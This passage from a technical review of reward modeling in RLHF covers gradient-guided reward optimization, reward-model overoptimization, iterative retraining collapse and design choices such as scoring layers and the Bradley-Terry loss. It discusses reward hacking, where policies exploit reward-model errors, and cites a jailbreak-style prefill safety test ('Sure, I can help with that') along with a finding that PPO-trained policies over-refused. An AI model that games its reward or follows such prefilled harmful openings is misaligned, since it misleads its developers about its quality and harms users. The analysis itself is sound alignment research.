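Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $C$ depends on the embeddings. The earlier probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 0.83, which gives a bound of $0.28C$ with GPT-2's vocabulary. For a more certain policy with an entropy of 0.1, the bound would be $0.10C$. Pretrained models are confident about most tokens, so the missing part should usually be small. But errors can build up over a long response, and the bound is loosest where the policy is undecided, which is often where the choice of word changes the answer.

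Even a small gap wouldn't show that the signal is correct, because the proof measures the distance to the derivative of a relaxed process, in which a soft token or a straight-through estimate replaces the sampled token, and that derivative can have the wrong sign. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so attention can pass back how an earlier state affected the probability of later tokens, but not which of those tokens raised the reward model's score. The reward model's own derivative, which DATC uses, contains information about that.

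Asadulaev and colleagues tested whether their theory predicts how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. They took 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, and ran 10 to 30 GRPO updates on each. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the right label.

The prediction multiplies the strength of the value-gradient signal by the remaining headroom, which is large when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For a reward of 0 or 1, one version of the headroom formula gives 0.007 at a success rate of 1%, 0.120 at 50% and 0.004 at 99%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60, where 1 means a perfect ordering. With 20 checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and neighboring checkpoints are not fully independent because they are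 so similar.

The researchers describe the setup as "controlled and partially toy-like" because they chose a differentiable reward so they could measure the value gradient exactly. The answer was also a single token, so the experiment didn't test whether attention assigns credit correctly across a long response, which was the puzzle the theory was meant to explain.

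## Whether a reward model's gradient leads to better text

A reward model's gradient can fail to improve text for two reasons. If a method feeds the reward model soft tokens, the input is unlike anything in its training data, so the score and its gradient may both be unreliable. If the input is real text, the score can still be wrong, and an optimizer will tend to find bad text that scores highly. Better ways of passing the gradient might solve the first problem, but they can't fix the second, and a more efficient search might reach that bad text sooner.

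### Mixing soft and real tokens

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) addresses the soft-token problem in diffusion language models. Its method, EntRGi, improves a response during generation without changing the model's weights. At each step, the diffusion model gives a probability distribution for every masked position. EntRGi passes an embedding for each position to the reward model, uses the reward's derivative to adjust the logits, and usually repeats this three times before it chooses a token.

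It is difficult to choose which embedding to pass to the reward model. A soft token $\bar e$, which is a mixture of token embeddings, can lie far from every real token's embedding. The straight-through estimator instead evaluates the reward's gradient at the embedding $e$ of a sampled token, which can lie far from $\bar e$. Both problems get worse as the language model becomes less certain about the next token, and they disappear when it is certain, because $\bar e$ and $e$ are then the same.

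EntRGi passes a blend of the two:

$$\hat e=(1-w)\,\bar e+w\,e,\qquad w=\frac{H}{\log|V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy at that position and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so $w$ runs from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when every token is equally likely. The derivative passes through $\bar e$, as in the straight-through estimator. With the three-token probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.83 and $w$ is 0.76. If the program samples the second token, the reward model receives 0.16 of the first embedding, 0.82 of the second and 0.02 of the third. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, $w$ falls to 0.10, but the mixture is close to the first token's embedding.

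Tejaswi and colleagues argue that this gives confident positions an accurate gradient while the uncertain positions around them contain something close to real words. They prove that the blend is always nearer to the soft token in embedding space than the sampled token is, but this doesn't guarantee a better gradient. In the earlier one-word example, any fixed blend still gives the same wrong-sign gradient on average. The blend is also still unfamiliar to the reward model in many cases, since $w$ is only about 0.36 to 0.55 at entropies of 4 to 6, which the paper calls moderate to high.

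### Results with diffusion models

The main experiment used Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, and a reward model with 1.7 billion. Dream generated four responses of up to 128 tokens for each prompt from three benchmarks. A separate judge model with 72 billion parameters also rated the text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity. The table averages the paper's results over the three benchmarks at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

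| Method | Reward, best of four | Reward, average response | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 3.25 | 1.17 | 4.03 |
| Soft tokens | 3.90 | 1.88 | 4.07 |
| Straight-through | 3.53 | 1.28 | 4.05 |
| EntRGi | 4.02 | 1.88 | 4.09 |

All three gradient methods raised the reward, but the outside judge gave them nearly the same scores. EntRGi scored 0.06 points higher than unguided generation on a five-point scale. The individual ratings behind these averages have standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03, so the text probably improved, but only slightly.

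Plain soft tokens did better than their unfamiliarity would suggest. They matched EntRGi on the average response and clearly beat the straight-through estimator. At a temperature of 0.1, soft tokens stayed slightly ahead of the straight-through estimator on the average response but fell well behind on the best of four, with a reward of 2.07 against 3.11. This suggests that the four responses were too similar, not that they were worse. Soft tokens may also do less harm in a diffusion model because most positions already hold real tokens by the later steps.

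Computing the gradient takes time that could be used to generate more samples. In a speed test on 32 prompts, EntRGi with one gradient step per token ran about as fast as unguided generation. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, its best response scored 2.64, compared with 2.49 for unguided generation. With a smaller reward model, its best response scored lower than the unguided one, 1.77 compared with 1.89. The average response improved with both reward models.

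The paper also partly addresses the problem of mismatched vocabularies. LLaDA, another diffusion model, shares only about half its tokens with the reward models in the study. The researchers kept the shared tokens and set the embeddings of the others to zero, so those tokens received no gradient. The gradient methods still achieved higher reward than choosing the best of four unguided responses.

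To train a policy, Tejaswi and colleagues generated guided responses and made the model more likely to write them. This resembles Gwern's proposal to optimize text first and imitate it afterward. After the same number of steps, the reward was up to 0.90 points higher than with a version of GRPO for diffusion models, although training took longer in three of four settings. The same reward model supplied the gradient and scored the runs. The scores also appear to come from the responses generated during training, which the gradient guided in this method, so part of the improvement over GRPO may not reflect what the policy learned.

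### Using the gradient to propose real tokens

A program can avoid giving the reward model unfamiliar input by using the derivative only to suggest which real token to try next. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) does this with ordinary left-to-right language models. Its method, GGRO, leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

The policy writes until the entropy of its next-token distribution passes a threshold, which marks the end of a passage. The reward model scores the passage, and its gradient predicts which other first token would have led to a higher score. The policy then rewrites the passage starting from that token. After up to eight attempts, the program keeps the passage with the highest actual score and moves on to the next one. An inaccurate gradient can therefore waste an attempt, but it can't cause a passage to be replaced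 by a lower-scoring one.

The largest gains came on a safety test that gives the model a harmful request and an opening it must continue, "Sure, I can help with that." A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the rest of the response was unsafe. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time without intervention, 34.3% when the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and 26.2% with GGRO. When Lin and Zhang replaced the candidates chosen using the gradient with ordinary samples from the policy, the attack's success rate rose from 26.0% to 38.0%.

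This is better evidence than a rise in reward, because the safety classifier played no part in the optimization. The result is also plausible, because once a response has begun by agreeing to help, the policy may rarely produce the words that would turn it into a refusal, so finding them by sampling is slow. The gradient can point to a token even when the policy gives it a low probability. GGRO did refuse more harmless requests than the best-of-64 method (3.6% against 0.4%), but fewer than the original model (6.0%).

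The gradient helped much less on other tasks. Removing it lowered accuracy from 95% to 93% on 100 science questions and from 54.0% to 52.9% on 210 harder questions from MMLU-Pro, a difference of about two questions in each case. In helpfulness comparisons on 150 prompts, judged by a Gemini model, GGRO's response won 45.3% of the time and the best of 64 samples won 44.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a weaker reward model, GGRO's lead over the next-best method on the safety test shrank to 1.1 points.

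The formula printed in the GGRO paper favors tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the reward, the opposite of what the paper's text describes. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, the gains came from trying unusual tokens rather than from following the gradient.

### Errors in scores for real text

Optimization can exploit a reward model's mistakes even when the reward model is scoring real text. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, then had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist noticed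 that the over-optimized samples in Stiennon and colleagues' appendix kept ending with the same rude phrase.

Optimization can cause this without a gradient. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score on ROUGE, the word-overlap measure. A learned reward model has different weaknesses, and theirs, for example, favored longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

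Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The policy trains against a proxy reward model, and the gold model then measures the quality of its text. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

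The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. The gain falls to 0.79 at a divergence of 100 and to zero at about 148.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed how much quality a policy gained at a given divergence but didn't prevent the eventual decline in quality.

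*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the newest measurements, which add the effect of the amount of preference data. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The paper's formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held both for picking the best of several responses and for policy tilting, which raises the reference model's probabilities for high-scoring responses. Neither procedure uses the derivative of the score with respect to the text, so the curves describe overoptimization without it.

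### Whether the gradient speeds up exploitation

A direct test would be to train two policies against the same proxy, one using the proxy's gradient and the other using only its scores, and compare their gold scores at equal KL divergence. None of the language-model experiments described above does this. GRADE's best-scoring policy drifted much further from the reference model than the policies it was compared with, and Tejaswi and colleagues don't report KL divergences.

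Lin and Zhang tested whether their method, GGRO, exploits the reward model by comparing it with picking the highest-reward sample, using equal computing time for both. As the number of samples grew to 48, picking the best one first raised and then lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, while the reward kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, but its reward leveled off, so it may have avoided exploitation by optimizing less. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if both methods reached the same reward or the same divergence.

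Tejaswi and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps per token from one to five and describe the outside judge's ratings as collapsing beyond four. But the drop is small. On RM-Bench, where the decline is clearest, the average rating over three reward models fell from 4.12 to 4.03 between four and five steps. The reward also fell slightly, from 8.05 to 7.94, whereas exploiting the reward model should raise the reward while quality falls. Unstable optimization would also fit these numbers.

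In theory, using the reward model's gradient should make no difference if optimization fully succeeds. The KL-penalized objective has a single best policy, so two exact optimizers with the same penalty would produce the same text and exploit the same errors in the reward model. Any difference must come from how close each optimizer gets to that policy in practice, which the gradient could affect a great deal.

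Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one bizarre response a full point more than every other response, and the reference model would write it once in a billion attempts. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the formula for the best policy gives that response a probability of about 33%. A policy-gradient run that starts from the reference model and samples a million responses will almost certainly never encounter it, so it can't learn to write it. A gradient that pointed toward the response could lead a policy there. On this argument, sampling is safer partly because it fails to find the best policy under the stated objective. The argument assumes that the gradient stays accurate far from the point where it is computed, which the one-word example gives reason to doubt.

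Comparing methods at equal KL divergence might also be misleading, because a policy can increase its divergence from the reference model by choosing different synonyms, which doesn't affect quality. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several samples, so comparing gradient methods at equal proxy scores would be a useful second test.

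Reward backpropagation works well in image generators, and Tejaswi and colleagues cite image research as a precedent for their finding that reward gradients need fewer training examples. But reaching a high score with fewer examples doesn't establish that the pictures are better, or that their scores depend less on errors in the reward model than the same scores reached by another method.

### Limiting the damage

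The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it mainly controls how far optimization goes. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. Stopping earlier would have worked about as well. As the example of the bizarre response shows, a penalty of ordinary strength can also be too small to offset the reward from a large exploit once an optimizer has found it.

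Another approach is to train several reward models and trust their scores less when they disagree. Suppose three models score a flawed response 3.0, 0.4 and 0.2 and a good one 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Averaging the scores favors the flawed response, 1.2 to 0.9, while taking the minimum favors the good one, 0.8 to 0.2. Taking the minimum protects against an error that only one model makes, but it doesn't help if all three learned the same mistake from the same comparisons. An optimizer with gradients could also search for responses that all three score too highly.

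Ensembles don't necessarily judge better than a single model either. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The ensembles averaged between 41.1% and 41.9%, compared with 42.7% for one ordinary reward model. The benchmark tested the ranking of fixed responses, so an ensemble might still hold up better under optimization. The paper's own method reached 46.0%. It adds a small network that learns which scores are plausible for a given hidden state, then adjusts the original score toward a more plausible value. Lochab and Zhang report that this method delayed exploitation of the reward model during reinforcement learning, but they don't claim to have eliminated it.

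### Finding errors so that people can correct them

Fast exploitation could even be useful during development. Gwern proposes using the gradient to expose several errors at once and then retraining the reward model, which doesn't require the optimized text to be good.

Christiano and colleagues found as early as 2017 that a reward model trained once, on a fixed set of comparisons, could lead to bizarre behavior, as nostalgebraist points out. But retraining on new labels helps only if they cover different errors. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post, apparently Gwern, deliberately let a music policy drift far from its reference model to collect bad examples for labeling. The policy kept producing slight variations on the same flaw, and the labels didn't seem to help.

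That attempt used PPO, so it didn't test whether gradient ascent would find a wider range of errors. Another commenter in the same discussion wrote that gradient ascent on the reward model had come up at CHAI, an AI safety research center at Berkeley, but that nobody there seemed to have pursued it. Gradient ascent would also need to find errors that the reward model makes on plausible text. If it mostly produces gibberish, annotators will teach the reward model to reject gibberish, and a policy that a KL penalty keeps close to ordinary language will exploit other errors.

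Retraining can also make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the current policy's responses. The policy then influences its own future rewards, which ordinary policy gradients ignore. In their analysis, a policy that took this influence into account would maximize

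$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\,I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's weights would change if this response had slightly more influence in retraining, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing those weights raises the policy's average reward. The brackets denote the dot product. If a bad response scores 1.2 now but retraining on it would lower the policy's later scores, the second term might be −0.5, which leaves an effective reward of 0.7.

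Without that correction, the policy can concentrate on the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting text can strengthen those errors instead of removing them. In small experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found this especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. They add an approximation of the missing term to the policy's training as a penalty. The penalty uses the reward model's derivative with respect to its own weights, not the text, so the policy can still sample ordinary tokens. They report that it prevented the collapse in a training run with Llama-3.2-1B. The underlying proof assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks.

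## Which reward model design choices have been tested

A reward model's errors limit every method that trains against it, whether or not the method uses the model's derivative. Much of the standard reward model design comes from the summarization system Stiennon and colleagues built in 2020. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt that system, they listed more than 20 implementation details but tested only a few against alternatives. Later experiments have tested several more, and some results contradict common practice.

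### The scoring layer

A single linear layer on top of a language model takes little compute and adds few parameters to learn from scratch. For GPT-2, these are 1,280 weights and a constant. This is a reason to expect the design to work, but it doesn't show that a deeper scoring network would do worse.

nostalgebraist suspected that the last hidden layer is a poor place to read a score. The final layers of a language model prepare its guess about the next token, and in doing so they may overwrite information about the text that a judge would need. nostalgebraist suggested trying a trainable mixture of several layers instead.

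The suspicion matched nostalgebraist's experience with a text-generating bot. The bot's selector, a network that predicts a kind of human preference, uses two new transformer blocks that read hidden states from layers 8 and 24 of a 42-layer generator. After many searches over the settings, nostalgebraist found that selectors did much better when they read layers near the middle.

That report includes no figures, and unlike a standard reward model, the selector used a generator with frozen weights, whose last layers stayed specialized for next-token prediction. Training a standard reward model updates all the layers, so the last ones can learn to carry information about quality, and middle layers might help much less. Reading the last layer is still a convention, but the bot is only a weak reason to change it.

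Huang and colleagues found the scoring layer more accurate than direct preference optimization's implicit reward, in line with the comparisons described earlier. That result doesn't show what kind of layer is best or where it should take its input from.

The layer's random initial weights also follow earlier work. Huang and colleagues draw them with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For GPT-2, this standard deviation is about 0.028. They treat the $1/(d+1)$ in the paper by Stiennon and colleagues as a typo, but the two formulas are equivalent if $1/(d+1)$ is the variance. Neither group reports testing another value.

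### Reading the score at the last token

The argument for reading the score at the last token is strong, because in a left-to-right model only that position has access to the whole response. For the same reason, the score at any earlier position is exactly what the model would give if the response stopped there. The model scores unfinished text unreliably because it was never trained to score responses that stop early.

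In the example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's last three outputs are −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Cutting off the question mark and the end token therefore lowers the score by 2.48, though the content hardly changes. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the end token were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. A low score for a partial response may mean only that the response is unfinished, so these outputs aren't a reliable way to judge which words were good.

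A network can learn to score partial responses if its training includes them. In the system Huang and colleagues describe, PPO's value network starts from the reward model's weights, then learns to predict the final reward from each position in the response. They call the result effectively a token-by-token reward model. PPO uses its predictions as a baseline, but the reward still comes from the complete response.

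Having a token that marks the end of the text matters more than which token it is. Huang and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy's remark that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a special token reserved for it. They advise against the common shortcut of also using the end token to pad short texts. Supervised training ignores padding, so it would ignore the end token too, and the policy would never learn to stop.

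### Starting weights and model size

Larger reward models agree with people more often, but the gains shrink as the models grow. Accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points when Huang and colleagues moved from 1 billion to 2.8 billion parameters, and by 2.0 points from 2.8 billion to 6.9 billion. Agreement with GPT-3.5's choices followed the same pattern, at about 40%, 73% and 77% for the three sizes. Accuracy was about the same on news summaries, which the reward models had never trained on, as on Reddit posts.

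The averages combine easy and hard comparisons. Labelers rated their confidence from 1 to 9, and the largest model was right on 79.5% of pairs marked 1, 59% of those marked 4, 58% for 6 and 76.5% for 9. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean very low confidence and can't explain the high accuracy there. However, they list no pairs marked 5, which suggests that 1 and 9 are strong preferences for opposite summaries and that the middle of the scale means indifference. If so, the model does well when people had a clear preference and only slightly better than chance otherwise.

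A more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to better text. In the summarization experiments by Swamy and colleagues, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one with 6.9 billion.

The choice of starting model can matter as much as size. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from a range of starting models and found that different post-trained versions of a language model, even within one family, produced reward models with different strengths. Among the existing reward models they tested, the one in Skywork's second series built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 84.1, while the one built on a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 78.4. Two of Malik and colleagues' own reward models, built on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, differed by only 3.3 points.

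Developers usually start the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, partly because that model has already been trained on the task and format. Malik and colleagues found that policies can do significantly worse after RLHF when the reward model comes from a different lineage, even if that reward model scores higher on the benchmark. This is a better reason to keep the two models in one family. It also weakens one objection to differentiating through the reward model, which is that the two models must share a vocabulary and so usually a family.

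### One pass through the data

The convention of training reward models for one epoch (one pass through the data) is based on early reports of overfitting. In the best-known report, Ouyang and colleagues trained on shuffled pairs from rankings of up to nine responses, so a single pass could update the model on the same response eight times. Their result is weak evidence that a second pass would cause overfitting on data in which each response appears only once.

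Malik and colleagues found that training a reward model for more than one epoch can improve its accuracy on their benchmark, contrary to what they call the accepted best practice. A reward model trained for longer might still be easier for a policy to exploit, since benchmark accuracy doesn't measure that. Developers can test whether more epochs improve accuracy on a particular dataset by checking held-out comparisons after each epoch.

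### Shifting and scaling the scores

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the average score arbitrary. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the average score on held-out comparisons was 2.1 for the 1-billion-parameter models and 4.8 for the largest ones. Among the 2.8-billion-parameter models, its standard deviation across random seeds was 2.4. Like Stiennon and colleagues, Huang and colleagues removed these offsets by adjusting the constant in the scoring layer.

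Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best, so this shift matters mainly when a system combines learned scores with fixed ones. If ordinary summaries averaged −3, the fixed score of −1 for a missing end token would reward the policy for never ending its summaries. Centering the scores near zero makes −1 more likely to work as a penalty.

Scaling the rewards can affect the trained policy. Some PPO code "whitens" the rewards in each batch, which here means rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 while keeping their average unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without this step. The policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which the GPT judge preferred less often, but the two kinds of policy did about equally well when compared at equal summary length.

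The summaries may be shorter because the code assigns a reward to each token, with the reward model's score on the last one. Suppose the rewards for five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.4. Whitening subtracts the average, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the average back, so the rewards become −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 2.2. The total is still 1, but every token before the last now carries a penalty of 0.3, and the policy can avoid some of these penalties by finishing sooner. Whether or not this is the cause, the experiment gives no reason to whiten rewards.

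### Whether pairwise training produces a ranking

The Bradley-Terry loss has drawn more theoretical doubt than any other part of reward model design. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern questions whether a network trained on isolated pairs learns a common scale of quality. It might memorize whatever happens to distinguish the two responses in each pair, and its judgments might be inconsistent, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

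Gwern's evidence comes from image generators that train against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Like a reward model, a discriminator learns from comparisons and outputs a number that looks like a quality score. But when Gwern used a well-trained one to rank real pictures of anime faces, odd pictures appeared at both ends of the ranking. He also cites a highly accurate discriminator that did no better than guessing on pictures it hadn't trained on.

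The standard reward model can't rank responses in a cycle, because it scores each response separately and numbers always have an order. It could still memorize its training pairs, but held-out tests are evidence that it does more than that. A model that had only memorized its training pairs would be right about half the time on new ones, whereas those of Huang and colleagues were right 63% to 69% of the time. Their test was also demanding, because it compared summaries from 241 pairings of policies, while the training data covered 47.

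*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains how so few comparisons per response can be enough. Statisticians normally use the Bradley-Terry model when each contestant plays many times. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models' answers, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each. Preference datasets usually compare each response only once, so $N$ responses have $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of $N\log N$.

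A reward model avoids this problem by computing every score from the response's embedding, a vector that represents the text, so a comparison between two responses also provides information about similar ones. Sports analysts similarly predict a new team's strength from its players and funding before its first match.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the differences between such a network's scores approach the true differences. The proof assumes that a true score exists, that it changes smoothly with the embedding, that labelers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. This answers Gwern's doubt in principle, but it doesn't show whether a few thousand ratings are enough.

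Comparisons that one response is almost certain to win are less useful for measuring the gap between the two responses' scores. An error of one percentage point in the network's predicted chance of winning puts the gap off by 0.04 if it predicts 51% when the truth is 50%, but by 0.70 if it predicts 98% when the truth is 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses of fairly similar quality.

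The exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each labeler misjudges the two responses by random amounts whose difference follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model. Once the scores are on a matching scale, the two models' predicted probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models. Choosing it from this family is largely a matter of convenience.

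### Regression and classification

Gwern proposed fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons with ordinary statistics, then training a network by regression to predict each response's score. A score contains more information than a win or a loss, and the network would need to process only one response at a time. The fitted scores would also show which comparisons to ask people for next, such as those between a promising new tune and the best one so far.

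The proposal works best when responses appear in several comparisons. If each appears only once, a fit that starts from the same assumptions about every response would give all winners the same score, say 0.6, and all losers −0.6. Regression on those scores would add no information to the original labels. Gwern suggests adding other information to the fit, such as the network's own estimates and the training round that produced each tune. He described this method but did not test it.

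Sun and colleagues suggest training on individual responses instead of pairs. Their method labels each response a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's logit as the score. Gwern's regression becomes close to this when each response appears in only one comparison. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen one, so the pairings need to be reasonably random. Otherwise, the labels depend too much on what each response was compared with, and a good response that lost to an excellent one counts as bad.

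*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model can be trained as a classifier because it only has to put responses in the right order. It reports that classifiers were an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets. The reward models used fixed embeddings, however, so the results may not carry over to the usual practice of training the whole network.

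To pick the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, but RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring response 83% of the time if the score gap is 0.8, and 96% of the time if the gap is 1.6. A developer could offset a uniform doubling of the scores by doubling $\beta$, but no single value of $\beta$ can correct scores that stretch some gaps and shrink others.

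The case for the Bradley-Terry loss therefore rests mainly on argument. The theory shows that it can recover meaningful scores, and long use shows it works well enough, but neither shows it is the best loss.

Sun and colleagues also question whether labelers should compare only responses to the same prompt. Two such responses from one model are often similar in quality, which makes labels unreliable. A Bradley-Terry labeler picks the better response 62% of the time when their scores differ by 0.5 and 88% when they differ by 2. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the scores, pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap in scores and so makes the labels more accurate.

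The proof assumes that people can compare a poem with a tax calculation as reliably as they compare two poems. Part of the wider gap also exists because some prompts are easier to answer well. Knowing which prompts are easier doesn't help a policy much, because it has to choose among responses to the prompt it receives.

### One score or a score for each token

A single score for a whole response makes credit assignment hard. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, get token-level scores from ordinary comparisons by training the reward model to generate text. Given a prompt and either response from a comparison, the model learns to output the preferred response, correcting rejected responses and copying preferred ones.

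A program scores a new response by comparing it with the reward model's output. Each token earns +1 until the two texts first differ. After that, the program gives the reward model the response up to each position and checks which token the model would generate next. The response's token earns 0 if it matches and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the policy writes "Paris is the capital of Canada" and the reward model outputs "Paris is the capital of France". The first five words score +1 each and "Canada" scores −1. This resembles nostalgebraist's proposal to mark the bad words, but annotators don't have to mark anything. The scores depend on decoded text, so the policy is still trained with PPO.

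Zhou and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on safety questions and on summaries of dialogues and Reddit posts. They also tested a version that gives PPO only the sum of the token scores. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each version to PPO with a standard reward model.

| Task and policy | Token-level scores | Summed into one score |
|---|---|---|
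| Safety, Gemma-2B | 87.7 | 74.1 |
| Safety, Llama2-7B | 75.6 | 71.6 |
| Dialogue summaries, Gemma-2B | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Dialogue summaries, Llama2-7B | 77.4 | 76.9 |
| Reddit summaries, Gemma-2B | 67.9 | 66.8 |
| Reddit summaries, Llama2-7B | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.5 |

Most of the advantage remains when PPO receives a single score for the whole response instead of one for each token. On summaries, scoring each token added almost nothing, so the improvement there must come mainly from how the reward model learns. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the benefit of token-level feedback, but their results support it mostly for safety.

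The safety results suggest why scoring individual tokens might matter for safety. Standard PPO taught the policies to refuse too much. For Llama2-7B, the average score from a separate helpfulness model fell from −2.65 to −12.23 with standard PPO, to −8.22 with the summed scores, and to only −4.03 with token-level scores. Refusing is an easy way to earn a good score for a whole response, whereas token-level scores can penalize the unsafe part without penalizing the rest.

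The new reward model was also less prone to length bias. In the dialogue data, the preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of pairs. Standard PPO lengthened Llama2-7B's summaries from 147 to 164, while both versions of the new method kept them at about 145.

The method works better with both positive and negative scores than with either alone. With only negative scores, Llama2-7B learned to give empty responses 86% of the time, because an empty response can't receive a penalty. With only positive scores, the policy still improved on the starting model but lost to the version trained with both more than twice as often as it won.

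The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, the standard PPO policies were poor. On dialogue summaries, the Llama2-7B policy beat the fine-tuned model it started from only 54% of the time, so better PPO settings might have closed part of the gap. Second, nearly all the margins of error that Zhou and colleagues print equal $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. This is the variance of a single win-or-lose judgment. It doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows, so it doesn't measure the precision of the win rate.

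The scoring rule penalizes good responses that are worded differently from the reward model's correction. If the policy had written "France's capital is Paris", it would have earned −1 at the first word. The policy therefore learns partly to imitate the reward model's writing. Even so, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the reward model's direct corrections 73% to 82% of the time.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

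A reward model can rank every response correctly and still work poorly for training if it gives the policy's usual responses nearly the same score. Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Accurate model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
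| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The rough model reverses A and B, so its accuracy is 67%. C scores 0.013 above the average with the accurate model and 0.7 above it with the rough one. The derivative of the average score with respect to C's logit is therefore 0.0026 with the accurate model and 0.14 with the rough one. At the start of training, true quality rises about 23 times as fast with the rough model, even though it also pushes the policy away from B instead of toward it.

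Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. But in practice, the model may already be using its whole range on text that the policy rarely writes. If it scores gibberish 0 and the best possible answer 1, the usual scaling leaves A, B and C as close together as before.

Razin and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses. It is 0.00006 for the accurate model in the example and 0.13 for the rough one. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the lower bound on that time ten times larger.

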